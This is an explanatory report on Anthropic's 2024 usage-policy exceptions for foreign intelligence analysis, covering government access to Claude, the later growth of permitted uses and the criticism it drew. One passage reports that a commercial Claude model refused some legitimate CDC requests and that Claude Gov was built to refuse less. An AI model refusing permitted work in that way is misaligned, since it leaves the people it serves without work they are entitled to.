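# Anthropic's June 2024 Usage-Policy Exceptions for Foreign Intelligence Analysis

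## What the usage policy forbade and what the June 2024 exceptions allowed

In June 2024, Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use its AI model, Claude, to analyze foreign intelligence. The company's usual rules for customers prohibited this, so it wrote exceptions for those agencies' contracts. The other rules still applied, including bans on designing weapons and running disinformation campaigns.

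Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its main product, Claude, is a family of large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, summarize documents and write computer code. Some people use Claude through Anthropic's own apps. Businesses and agencies more often build it into their own software, sometimes through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). All of them accept Anthropic's usage policy, a public list of what customers may not do with Claude, and a customer who breaks it can lose access. Because the policy binds customers by contract, not by law, Anthropic can agree to waive parts of it for a particular customer.

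### The rules before the exceptions

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on September 15, 2023, then called the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), had no clause that let Anthropic agree on different restrictions with a government customer. An intelligence agency had to follow the same rules as a marketing firm, and several of those rules prohibited much of what intelligence agencies do.

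The usage policy forbade anyone from using Claude to target or track a person's location, behavior or communication without that person's consent. A separate rule for businesses banned gathering information on an individual or group in order to track them, target them or report on their identity. Anthropic's examples were facial recognition, covert tracking, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications". It did not define the last phrase, which in military usage means software that shows commanders where forces are and helps direct them. The policy also forbade almost all police work. US law enforcement organizations could use Claude for back-office jobs such as accounting and summarizing documents, and for analyzing data to find missing persons "and other applications", so long as the work did not impair anyone's civil liberties. The policy banned using Claude to design,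 market, help distribute or "utilize" weapons.

Anthropic replaced this text with a version effective June 6, 2024 and renamed it the Usage Policy. In *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, a support article, the company said it had refined and restructured the policy, with new requirements for high-risk uses and new disclosure rules. Most of the bans relevant here were only modestly edited. In Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), the tracking ban covers a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication" and still names facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management. It is now one of the universal standards, which apply to every user. The law enforcement ban kept its exceptions but no longer limited them to US organizations, and the exception for missing persons now mentioned human trafficking cases. Anthropic added "produce" and "modify"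 to the forbidden acts in the weapons clause and dropped "utilize".

The new version also includes a sentence, absent from the 2023 version, in which Anthropic reserves the right to tailor the restrictions in its contracts with some government customers to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". It may do this only if it judges that the contract's restrictions and the applicable safeguards are together adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses.

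This tailoring clause gives notice that a contract might permit exceptions, but it permits nothing by itself, and "tailor" could mean tightening a rule as well as relaxing one. An agency that buys Claude without a special contract must follow the ordinary usage policy. The standard terms that Anthropic publishes through Carahsoft, a company that resells software to US agencies, bind the buyer to that policy and require it to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how it uses the service.

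### The announcement, term by term

Anthropic disclosed the exceptions in late June 2024, in a post titled *Expanding Access to Claude for Government*. Much of the post explained where agencies could get Claude. Two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, were in the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, a catalog from which bodies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency can buy software. Both were also now in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for US government work. The post discussed civilian uses first, such as citizen services and document review, then presented the exceptions as one example of how Anthropic was adapting its service agreements to governments. An agency that could buy Claude in the marketplace still needed a contract containing the exception before it could use Claude to analyze intelligence.

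Only "carefully selected government agencies" could get such a contract. Anthropic did not explain in the post how it would select them. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI to defense customers* (2024), published that November by the technology news site TechCrunch, quotes Anthropic on one factor, the agency's willingness to engage in "ongoing dialogue" with the company. This factor concerns an agency's attitude more than its conduct, and it is hard to see how an outsider could check it.

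What these agencies could do was "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Each part of the phrase narrows the permission.

"Legally authorized" means that the agency must have the legal power to do the work. For US agencies, that power comes mainly from Executive Order 12333, which sets out what each intelligence agency may do, and from statutes such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Legal authority was not enough on its own, because Anthropic still forbade many lawful government activities, such as building weapons. In practice, the condition leaves much to the agency's judgment, since its own lawyers normally decide what its authorities cover.

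"Foreign" means the work concerns other states, and groups and people abroad. "Analysis" matters most, because Anthropic's exception is for interpreting information. Intelligence work also includes collecting information, by intercepting messages or recruiting sources, and acting on it, with a diplomatic protest, an arrest or an air strike.

Anthropic gave three examples of what the exceptions allowed, introduced by "such as", so the list is not exhaustive. The first was combating human trafficking. The ordinary policy already allowed police some analysis of data on missing persons, but an intelligence agency mapping a smuggling network overseas would need to track people who are not missing and have not consented. The second was identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns. Claude could help expose a foreign propaganda operation, but using it to run one was still banned. The third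 was warning of potential military activities, which Anthropic presented as a way of "opening a window for diplomacy".

The exceptions also had a technical limit, applying "at present" only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous capabilities but give a would-be attacker little more than a search engine would. The terms quoted by TechCrunch expressed the same limit by excluding systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" or show "low-level autonomous capabilities", which is how Anthropic had defined the next tier, ASL-3. The limit would matter only once stronger models arrived, because in June 2024 Anthropic had no model above ASL-2 on the market, and the words "at present" left the company free to change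 it.

Anthropic chooses the agencies and judges whether the safeguards are adequate. It also promised to evaluate its partnerships and their impacts regularly. Neither the policy nor the announcement gives an outside body a role in these decisions or evaluations.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst at an agency with such a contract pastes in two hundred intercepted text messages between soldiers in a foreign army and asks Claude to summarize any signs that their units are moving.

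Under the ordinary June 2024 policy, this most likely breaks the tracking ban, which covers both "communication" and "physical location". The soldiers have not agreed to let anyone read their messages, and the analyst wants Claude to work out from them where the soldiers are going. The request also comes close to breaking the privacy rule against gaining access to confidential information without permission. If the summary goes straight to officers who are moving their own troops, the ban on battlefield management might apply too.

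A lawyer for the agency could argue that the analyst is following a brigade and not a person, or that summarizing messages that someone else intercepted last week isn't tracking. With the exception in its contract, the agency doesn't need either argument. The summary is foreign intelligence analysis, very close to Anthropic's own example of military warning, and it is allowed if the agency has the legal authority for it. Anthropic named a permitted activity but never listed which clauses it was waiving, and the natural reading is that the tracking and privacy rules are waived only as far as that activity requires.

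The analyst's next requests could easily fall outside it:

- A program to break into the army's message server and fetch more texts. This is collection, and the ban on malicious cyber operations covers it.
- Forged orders in a commander's name, to send the units down the wrong road. This is action by deception. The ordinary policy forbids impersonating people and spreading misleading information, and Anthropic stated that the ban on disinformation campaigns remained.
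- A ranking of the units as targets, with a suggested time to strike. The analyst has now moved from interpreting to acting, and runs into the ban on the use of weapons as well as the one on battlefield management.
- A profile of one soldier's cousin in Ohio, put together from American phone records. This is domestic surveillance.

The original summary is a harder case because it may be precise enough for an artillery officer to act on without asking Claude anything else. Anthropic described warning as a way to give diplomats more time, but the exception's published wording does not limit who reads the analysis afterwards or what they do with it. The ordinary ban on facilitating acts of violence might cover such use if a given contract keeps the ban, though applying it to a military customer would require some interpretation.

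### The bans that remained

Anthropic listed the remaining bans in its June announcement and on a help-center page titled "Exceptions to our Usage Policy", and the two lists differ. On the help-center page, which was online by November 2024, the company wrote that with selected government entities it "may allow foreign intelligence analysis in accordance with applicable law".

| Ban that remains | June 2024 announcement | Help-center page | Closest rule in the June 2024 usage policy |
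|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation campaigns | Named | Named | No creating and spreading of deceptive information about people, groups or laws |
| Design or use of weapons | Named | Named | No producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing of weapons; use not mentioned |
| Censorship | Named | Named | No identifying of content to censor for a government |
| Malicious cyber operations | Named | Named | No unauthorized access to computer systems or networks |
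| Domestic surveillance | Not named | Named | No tracking of anyone without consent, at home or abroad |

In both the announcement and the help-center page, Anthropic wrote that "all other" restrictions remain and gave these as examples, so a ban still applies even if one list omits it. Still, the announcement's omission of domestic surveillance matters, because the ordinary tracking ban doesn't distinguish between foreigners and citizens. An exception to that ban for foreign intelligence therefore needs a stated limit, which the help-center page provides by listing "domestic surveillance". TechCrunch reported this limit on November 7, 2024, so the public could know of it by then. In a 2026 statement, Anthropic wrote that its contracts with the Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, had never included "mass domestic surveillance". That is consistent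 with the help-center page, although "mass" makes the claim narrower.

Anthropic announced that its existing restriction on "the design or use of weapons" would remain, but the weapons clause then in force no longer mentioned use. The 2023 clause had, with the word "utilize". The omission probably matters less in practice than a strict reading suggests, because the June 2024 policy also forbids facilitating any act of violence against individuals or groups, and battlefield management was still on the list of banned applications. There is no sign that Anthropic deleted the verb to allow weapons use. But an agency's lawyers will read the contract and the policy before they read a blog post, and the public documents don't show whether a given contract had its own clause on using weapons.

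The contracts would settle it, but Anthropic did not publish them, name the agencies it had selected, or say how many there were. The announcement and the help-center page are summaries written by one party to the agreements. A little more detail emerged in March 2026, when Anthropic sued the US government. PPC Land's *Anthropic sues US government over Claude ban and supply chain label* reports that the company had a government-specific addendum to the usage policy, which permitted analysis of "lawfully collected foreign intelligence information". That wording supports the reading in the worked example that somebody else has already lawfully collected the messages by the time Claude sees them.

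### The policy today

Anthropic has since rewritten the ordinary policy more than once and agreed to wider government uses in later contracts. It simplified the law enforcement rules in its August 2025 *Usage Policy Update* and said the new wording did not change what was allowed. The current version is dated November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms.

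The current text is stricter on intelligence work than the June 2024 version. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now extends the tracking ban to movements, online activities and associations, even when the tracking is done "through analysis of previously collected data". An agency could no longer successfully argue that summarizing intercepts it already holds isn't tracking, so its analysts would need an exception. The weapons clause has also closed most of its earlier gap, since it forbids developing or operating software for the operation of weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement".

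The tailoring clause is worded exactly as it was in June 2024. Anthropic can still sign a contract that relaxes its ordinary rules for a government customer, however strict those rules become, if it judges the safeguards adequate.

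## How Claude reached intelligence and defense agencies, and how the permitted uses grew

Besides a contractual exception, intelligence agencies needed access to Claude on the classified networks where they keep their secrets. Those networks have no connection to the public internet, so an analyst can't open Anthropic's website and paste in an intercept. Anthropic got its models onto these networks with the help of companies that already worked on them.

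### From model to agency

Anthropic trains a model and gives a finished copy to a cloud company, usually AWS, which runs it on servers the government has approved for data of a certain sensitivity. A contractor such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies, builds Claude into its product. The agency's staff then use Claude inside that product, alongside the agency's own data.

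The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, says that Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems is only to provide the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and behavior. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its responses with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. Because it can't patch a deployed model the way a software company patches a program, it has to train a replacement, which must then be tested too.

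Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude came under usage terms that a contractor had accepted, which left the people typing the prompts one contract further from Anthropic. Anthropic had announced its June 2024 exceptions as something for selected agencies, but the court described the Pentagon's terms as a usage policy to which the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, likewise wrote in a March 2026 memo of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

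### The Palantir and AWS partnership

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with AWS to give US intelligence and defense agencies access to the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models. The service had gone live earlier that month. Agencies would use Claude through Palantir's AI Platform, and Palantir also supplied the secure environment that hosted the models. AWS supplied the underlying cloud infrastructure and Amazon SageMaker, a managed service for running machine-learning models.

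Palantir's environment was accredited at Impact Level 6 (IL6). Impact Levels are the Pentagon's scale for deciding which data a cloud system may hold. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information. Levels 4 and 5 cover "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, with level 5 for the more sensitive data. Level 6 covers classified information up to "secret", which is one step below top secret, according to TechCrunch's report on the deal. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, grants the accreditation, and only a limited number of companies, including Palantir and AWS, have it at level 6. Working through Palantir gave Anthropic a faster route into classified work, because Palantir already had the environment and the customers.

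The companies described the uses in general terms. Claude would process large amounts of complex data quickly, find patterns and trends, help review and prepare documents, and help officials make better-informed decisions in "time-sensitive situations" while leaving the decisions to them. Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said it would "dramatically improve intelligence analysis". The only result the companies offered came from insurance. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 78 AI agents built with Claude had cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. That may well be true, but it's weak evidence of how Claude would handle intercepted messages written to mislead whoever reads them.

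In the announcement, the companies gave no usage terms or list of forbidden uses, and they didn't mention the usage policy or the exceptions. The terms on Anthropic's help-center page, which TechCrunch quoted the same day, probably applied. Most of the uses the companies named look like office work, which the ordinary policy already allowed. An agency would need the exception because of the data it analyzed. The tracking ban would restrict looking for patterns in a foreign officer's phone calls, but not in supply orders.

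It's less clear whether this was the first time intelligence and defense agencies used Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dated their use, through Palantir, from November 2024 in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit. But in July 2025 Anthropic dated its earliest federal deployments, in national security, to "more than a year ago", which would mean by mid-July 2024. Small trials on AWS's intelligence marketplace could explain the difference, though neither the court nor Anthropic mentioned any.

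### Claude Gov

A contract can permit a request that the model still refuses, because Anthropic trains its commercial models to decline some requests and that training doesn't change with a customer's terms. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An intelligence agency would have more trouble, because much of its ordinary work looks suspicious coming from a member of the public. For instance, someone outside government who asks for a summary of a classified document probably has a leaked copy.

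Anthropic therefore built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon had been using them through partner platforms since March 2025, before Anthropic announced them on June 6 in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Anthropic wrote that the models refuse less when they handle classified material and are better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, languages and dialects that matter to national security, and cybersecurity data. Only people working in classified environments had access. The court noted that Claude Gov can analyze documents marked "Top Secret", so it goes a level higher than the environment Palantir used in 2024.

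The changes came at least partly from customers' complaints and requests. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, spoke of "incorporating real-world feedback" in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, gives a broader list of what the models refuse less often, covering military operations and threat analysis as well as classified documents. Anthropic also said that Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, but the launch post contains no test results.

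The launch post also suggests that the permitted uses were already growing. Anthropic wrote that national security customers might use its systems for anything from "strategic planning and operational support" to intelligence analysis and threat assessment. Strategic planning and operational support are not foreign intelligence analysis. The ordinary policy would allow some of that work, such as scheduling repairs for a fleet of trucks, but not planning an attack, and Anthropic didn't explain in the post where the line was.

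### Approvals and contracts in 2025

Several approvals and contracts followed within about three months. The security approvals covered which data Claude could handle and whether Anthropic could do secret work, but they did not expand what agencies were allowed to do with the model.

On June 11, 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude had approval for work at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which customers use AI models, in AWS's government cloud. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government's system for approving cloud services, and High is its strictest level. Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025) reports that AWS's cloud received the authorization to host the models, and that Meta's Llama models got the same clearance. Claude had reached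 secret data through Palantir seven months before it had this approval for unclassified data.

In *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), Anthropic listed only two models for AWS GovCloud, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku, both first released in the first half of 2024, and said newer ones might follow. In July 2026, AWSInsider's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (2026) reported that government customers could use Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 there.

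Anthropic also needed clearance as a company to support classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors for the Pentagon, gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. The court gave no date for the clearance but noted that Anthropic's usage restrictions were in place at the time and that the Pentagon did not then treat them as a security risk.

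In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement was an "other transaction", a type of contract that lets the Pentagon buy prototypes outside most of its usual purchasing rules. Anthropic planned to identify where its models could help most, build prototypes trained further on Pentagon data, and help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. In its complaint, Anthropic called this its first direct agreement with that office and noted that Google, OpenAI and xAI had received similar awards with the same maximum value. The work seems to have stayed at an early stage, with Anthropic proposing uses and the Pentagon saying Claude was the best option for some of them. Meanwhile, Claude's day-to-day use on classified networks continued through contractors.

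The last deal was with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. The GSA had added Claude to its list of approved products, and Anthropic promised simpler buying and "unique pricing" in *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude*. In August 2025 Anthropic and the GSA announced an arrangement called OneGov to supply Claude to all three branches of government. The court wrote that the product was Claude Gov. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule that only people in classified environments could use Claude Gov, and most of these customers probably got a version for ordinary government work. The GSA ended the arrangement in early 2026, after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

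### From analysis to cyber operations and collection

In October 2025, Axios reported that Anthropic was preparing to permit more uses. *Scoop* (2025), which relied on one unnamed source, reported four planned changes to the company's policies for national security customers. The source said Anthropic had been considering the changes for months, as AI models became more capable and reliable. Anthropic did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

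| Date | Uses permitted or planned | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Permitted: foreign intelligence analysis | Anthropic's public announcement |
| October 2025 | Planned: cyber operations with a human in the loop; recommendations about collected foreign intelligence; content for military purposes, such as war games and training materials; test environments for exploring future uses | One unnamed source quoted by Axios |
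| January 2026 | Permitted: activities including foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection | The court's account of the terms that the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to |

The January 2026 entry is the best evidence of what the contracts allowed, but the court took these facts from evidence Anthropic had filed and treated them as undisputed, so it never had to test them against a rival account. The court also described the terms in force that month without saying when they had changed, so the wider permissions could date from late 2025 or from well before. By January, the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over the remaining restrictions, and it isn't clear whether the new permissions resulted from those talks or from the review that Axios described.

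Moving from interpretation to recommendations is a significant step, because an analyst who asks what to do about a set of intercepts gets a proposal for action, even if a person still decides. In the plan Axios reported, though, the intelligence had already been collected. The January 2026 terms went further and allowed "certain" collection, with no public explanation of which kinds.

In the earlier example of the analyst reading soldiers' messages, the exception did not cover a program to break into the army's message server, because that was both collection and a cyber operation. By January 2026, a Pentagon user might have been allowed to ask for such a program. It is unknown whether a person would have had to approve each step. Axios's source mentioned a human in the loop, but the court did not say whether the final terms required one.

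Other evidence suggests that Claude was doing some of this work. In a February 26, 2026 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2026) said the Pentagon and other agencies used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. In its complaint the next month, the company said Claude could autonomously complete complex software projects for "offensive and defensive cyber operations". Because the complaint describes what Claude can do, it is weaker evidence of what any agency had done with it.

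### Does "malicious" leave room for both?

In June 2024, Anthropic said that its ban on "malicious cyber operations" would remain. By January 2026, it permitted offensive cyber operations. The two positions could be consistent if "malicious" means criminal or not authorized by any government. On that reading, the ban would cover a hacker who breaks into a hospital but not a military unit that disables an enemy's radar under lawful orders.

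Anthropic's rules don't fit that reading very well. The June 2024 usage policy banned unauthorized access to computer systems, with no exception for states. In 2025 Anthropic added a section on "malicious" computer and network compromise, which it contrasted with finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. If consent is the test, every offensive operation against an adversary is malicious, even a legal one, because a foreign army does not consent to an attack on its servers.

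Even if lawful offensive operations were never "malicious", the original exception was for analysis and did not permit them. Axios's source also described cyber operations as something new, saying that customers were then using Claude only for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats. Anthropic most likely changed the terms between 2024 and 2026. A company can renegotiate its contracts, but Anthropic does not appear to have announced the change when it made it, so anyone relying on the 2024 post would have been wrong about what was allowed.

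### What happened to the ASL-2 limit

The ASL-2 limit on the June 2024 exceptions had no effect until May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could no longer rule this out and was acting as a precaution. Taken literally, the 2024 limit now barred intelligence customers from Anthropic's best model.

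Anthropic has never publicly said what happened to the limit. It does not mention the government exceptions in the change log it has kept for its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, which covers a complete rewrite in February 2026 and further revisions up to May.

There is indirect evidence that the limit no longer applied by early 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, has a section on a version of Claude Gov based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The report also lists the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4 as Anthropic's most capable model with only ASL-2 protections, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 must have had stronger protections, unless Anthropic classed the government version differently. Claude Gov came with the contract addendum that permits foreign intelligence analysis, so agencies were almost certainly using the exception with a model that the 2024 wording would have excluded.

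The announcement said the ASL-2 limit applied "at present," so dropping it would not have broken a promise. ASL-3 protections also need not hinder analysts. When those protections began, their real-time filters for dangerous answers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic could exempt vetted customers from some of the filters. But the ASL-2 limit was the only published condition that tied the exceptions to how powerful the model was. If Anthropic has replaced it with another such condition, it hasn't published the new one.

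## Anthropic's reasons and the critics who thought the exceptions went too far

In 2024, Anthropic defended its intelligence work mostly by arguing that it benefited the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later put more emphasis on the contest between democracies and autocracies. Hardly anyone seems to have objected when Anthropic announced the exceptions in June 2024. Criticism grew that November, after the company's deal with Palantir.

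### Public benefit and early warning

In the June announcement, Anthropic presented intelligence analysis as another way to help governments do their jobs. It wrote that AI, used responsibly, could transform how "elected governments serve their constituents and promote peace and security". One reason to trust elected governments with uses that Anthropic denies to private customers is that they answer to voters and their agencies get their powers from the law. Anthropic left that argument mostly implicit, and neither the announcement nor the tailoring clause limits the exceptions to elected governments.

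Anthropic's most specific argument was that early warning of an attack gives a government time to prevent or deter it through diplomacy. Warning can do that, but it also helps people prepare to fight. From late 2021, the United States warned publicly that Russia might invade Ukraine. Diplomacy failed to stop the invasion, and the warnings probably helped Ukraine's army more than they helped negotiators.

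Anthropic also cited AI safety, writing that working with governments was essential for the world to get safely through the arrival of much more powerful AI. It had recently let the UK's AI Safety Institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its US counterpart. A company can allow such testing without selling to intelligence agencies, but officials who use the models every day will probably understand them better.

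### Democracies and autocracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI, use the lead to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperated. When the Pentagon awarded Anthropic its agreement in July 2025, Anthropic likewise wrote that democracies must maintain "technological leadership to protect against authoritarian misuse". Amodei made the case most bluntly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), where he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. By this reasoning, if autocracies will use AI for spying anyway, refusing to sell Claude to a democracy's spies only puts that democracy behind.

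Scientific American quotes Amodei as backing national defense except where it "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". In a January 2026 essay, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in its August ruling, he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". He repeated the point in the February statement, writing that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Daily Nous, a philosophy site, reprinted part of the statement in *Anthropic’s Statement on the Department of War’s Demands*. It conceded that some readers would dismiss the statement as marketing but thought the issues were interesting anyway.

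The argument fits the exceptions fairly well, since spying on a foreign army defends a democracy, while spying on its own citizens makes it more like an autocracy. But it gives foreigners very little protection. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter on the 2026 post *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation?* complained that a company hoping to benefit humanity should treat everyone alike, "without privileging its home country". The usual answer is that a person's own government can arrest them and a foreign one normally can't. That is a good reason to worry more about domestic surveillance, but it doesn't justify ignoring surveillance of foreigners.

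Other critics thought the entente strategy itself was dangerous. In *evhub's Shortform*, Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked LessWrong readers what the company should do differently. One reader wondered whether Amodei's advocacy had sped up an international race, and wanted more effort to cooperate with Chinese AI leaders. Amodei's argument depends on the assumption that China wouldn't slow down if the democracies did, and his critics think Anthropic hasn't tried hard enough to find out whether that's true.

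### Why tailor the rules at all?

Anthropic tailored its bans by contract instead of keeping them for everyone or dropping them all for governments. It has said little about why, beyond wanting to balance beneficial uses against potential harms, but the case for this approach is easy to reconstruct.

The general rules have to work for millions of anonymous users. When one of them asks Claude to infer someone's location from their messages, the user is more likely to be a stalker than a spy, so a flat ban makes sense. An intelligence agency has defined legal powers, its own lawyers and, in most democracies, legislative oversight. If Anthropic applied the flat ban to agencies too, they would probably buy a model from a company with looser rules. If it waived every rule, only the law would restrain them, and legislators wrote much of that law before AI could read millions of messages in an afternoon.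 A contract lets Anthropic waive one rule for one customer and keep the others, though this depends on Anthropic judging well and the customer keeping its word.

### A quiet June and a louder November

Anthropic published the announcement on June 26, 2024, according to Plushcap (2024), a site that indexes company blogs. People reposted and summarized it, but there is no sign of a prominent objection that month from AI ethics researchers, civil liberties groups or former staff. That may be because Anthropic put the exceptions in the middle of a post about cloud marketplaces, and because the post didn't involve a well-known defense contractor, as the November news did.

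By then Anthropic's competitors had also changed their rules. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept its ban on developing or using weapons. In November Meta opened its Llama models to US national security work through contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, called this a major change in Meta's policy. OpenAI relaxed its rule for every customer, while Anthropic kept its general bans and made exceptions to them.

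Anthropic's public rules on surveillance also stayed comparatively strict. Gizmodo later relayed a report that they had fewer exceptions than competitors' rules. OpenAI, for instance, restricted only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might allow legal monitoring.

### Secret terms, with Anthropic as the judge

Under the tailoring clause, Anthropic alone decides whether a contract's safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can't read the contract. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* warns that the public bans, including those on weapons development and surveillance, may therefore not apply to government customers, and that the exceptions have "no public disclosure mechanism". ConductAtlas sells compliance advice, so it has a reason to find risks, but it describes the clause accurately. In evhub's thread, a commenter asked Anthropic to publish a list of every exception and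 to sign only contracts that let the company check whether classified programs keep to the terms.

Another Anthropic employee replied to similar criticism in November 2024, saying they had confirmed internally that the Palantir partnership was still subject to the terms in the June announcement. This is useful evidence, but only about that deal at that time. A skeptic answered that very few employees had probably seen the contracts, and that classification might stop those few from discussing them.

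The objection about secrecy has held up well, even against the better defense that companies rarely publish their contracts and an intelligence agency may have good reasons to hide which tools it uses. That defense justifies hiding the customers' names and the details of their work more than the types of exception. Anthropic disclosed one type, foreign intelligence analysis, without any obvious harm to the agencies. It could presumably have disclosed "offensive cyber operations" in the same way when it began to permit them.

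### The dispute over "for example"

On its help-center page, Anthropic gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it may allow selected government entities to do. It added that all other restrictions "remain", including the ban on disinformation campaigns. LessWrong users have argued since November 2024 about whether that second statement covers every government contract.

The critics read "for example" as applying to both sentences, which would then describe only one possible contract. On that reading, Anthropic could sign another contract that permits disinformation, and the page would still be accurate. Anthropic's defenders read "for example" as applying only to the permission, which would make the sentence about the remaining bans a general rule for every government customer.

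The wording favors the critics. "All other" restrictions can only mean those not covered by the permission in the example. The tailoring clause, which the example illustrates, doesn't limit which rules Anthropic may relax. So the page contains no promise about every contract, although a casual reader would probably think it did. Anthropic could have settled the matter by adding three or four words. The contracts did later vary, and by January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, which the example does not mention.

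The accusation in *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation?* is harder to judge. The post, written by an EU citizen, notes that by 2026 Anthropic was publicly defending only two red lines, on domestic surveillance and on killing without human input. It concludes from this that Anthropic now accepts disinformation, and expresses a fear that the US military will use Claude to persuade Europeans to give up Greenland. It also cites an earlier US military operation that spread vaccine misinformation in the Philippines.

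A commenter objected that Anthropic could be willing to bargain over a rule without being "okay" with everything it forbids. That is true, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had agreed in its talks with the Pentagon to drop most of its restrictions, and that there were only two it refused to give up. The disinformation ban was probably among those it was willing to drop. There is no public evidence that any agency has used Claude for disinformation.

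### From warning to targeting

The summary of soldiers' messages in the earlier example could help an artillery officer as well as a diplomat. Military planners treat warning and targeting as closely related tasks and group them under the acronym ISTAR, for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance.

A month before the Palantir deal, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker criticized the use of commercial AI models for such work in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They argued that policymakers had fixated on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected a nearer danger. Commercial models can contain personal data from their training, which could then feed into the target lists of automated weapons. The models also give adversaries new ways to attack the military systems that rely on them. The paper is about commercial models in general, but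 the ASL-2 limit on the June exceptions is a good example of what it criticizes, because Anthropic based the limit on a model's potential for catastrophic misuse and not on who would act on its analysis.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wrote that private companies should not be involved in "operational decision-making", and that its own limits were about "high-level usage areas". On that view, Anthropic decides whether analysis is allowed and the military decides what to do with the results. This division of labor is reasonable, because maps and satellite photographs help with targeting too, and a rule that allowed only analysis with no military use would allow almost nothing. But anyone who gives this reply also accepts the critics' main point, that a ban on weapons use doesn't keep Claude's work out of decisions about whom to strike.

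Fortune (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had confirmed Claude Opus was key to its preparations for the US and Israeli strike on Iran. This shows how far Claude's work had moved from the diplomacy in the announcement. Anthropic had also changed its own description, saying in a 2026 statement that it had "supported American warfighters since June 2024". Fortune's report doesn't show that the 2024 exception led to the strike, because "preparations" could cover anything from logistics to choosing targets, and by then the permitted uses went well beyond analysis.

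### Palantir and the meaning of safety

When Anthropic announced the Palantir partnership, Futurism wrote that it seemed at odds with the company's claim to put "safety at the frontier". The site pointed to Palantir's $480 million US Army contract for the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to identify targets, and questioned whether a chatbot that makes things up should be given secret intelligence. Civil liberties groups have long accused Palantir of helping the US government with surveillance, particularly through its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, as Fortune (2026) reported. Palantir can point to its privacy and civil liberties team of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, and to an ethics hotline for employees.

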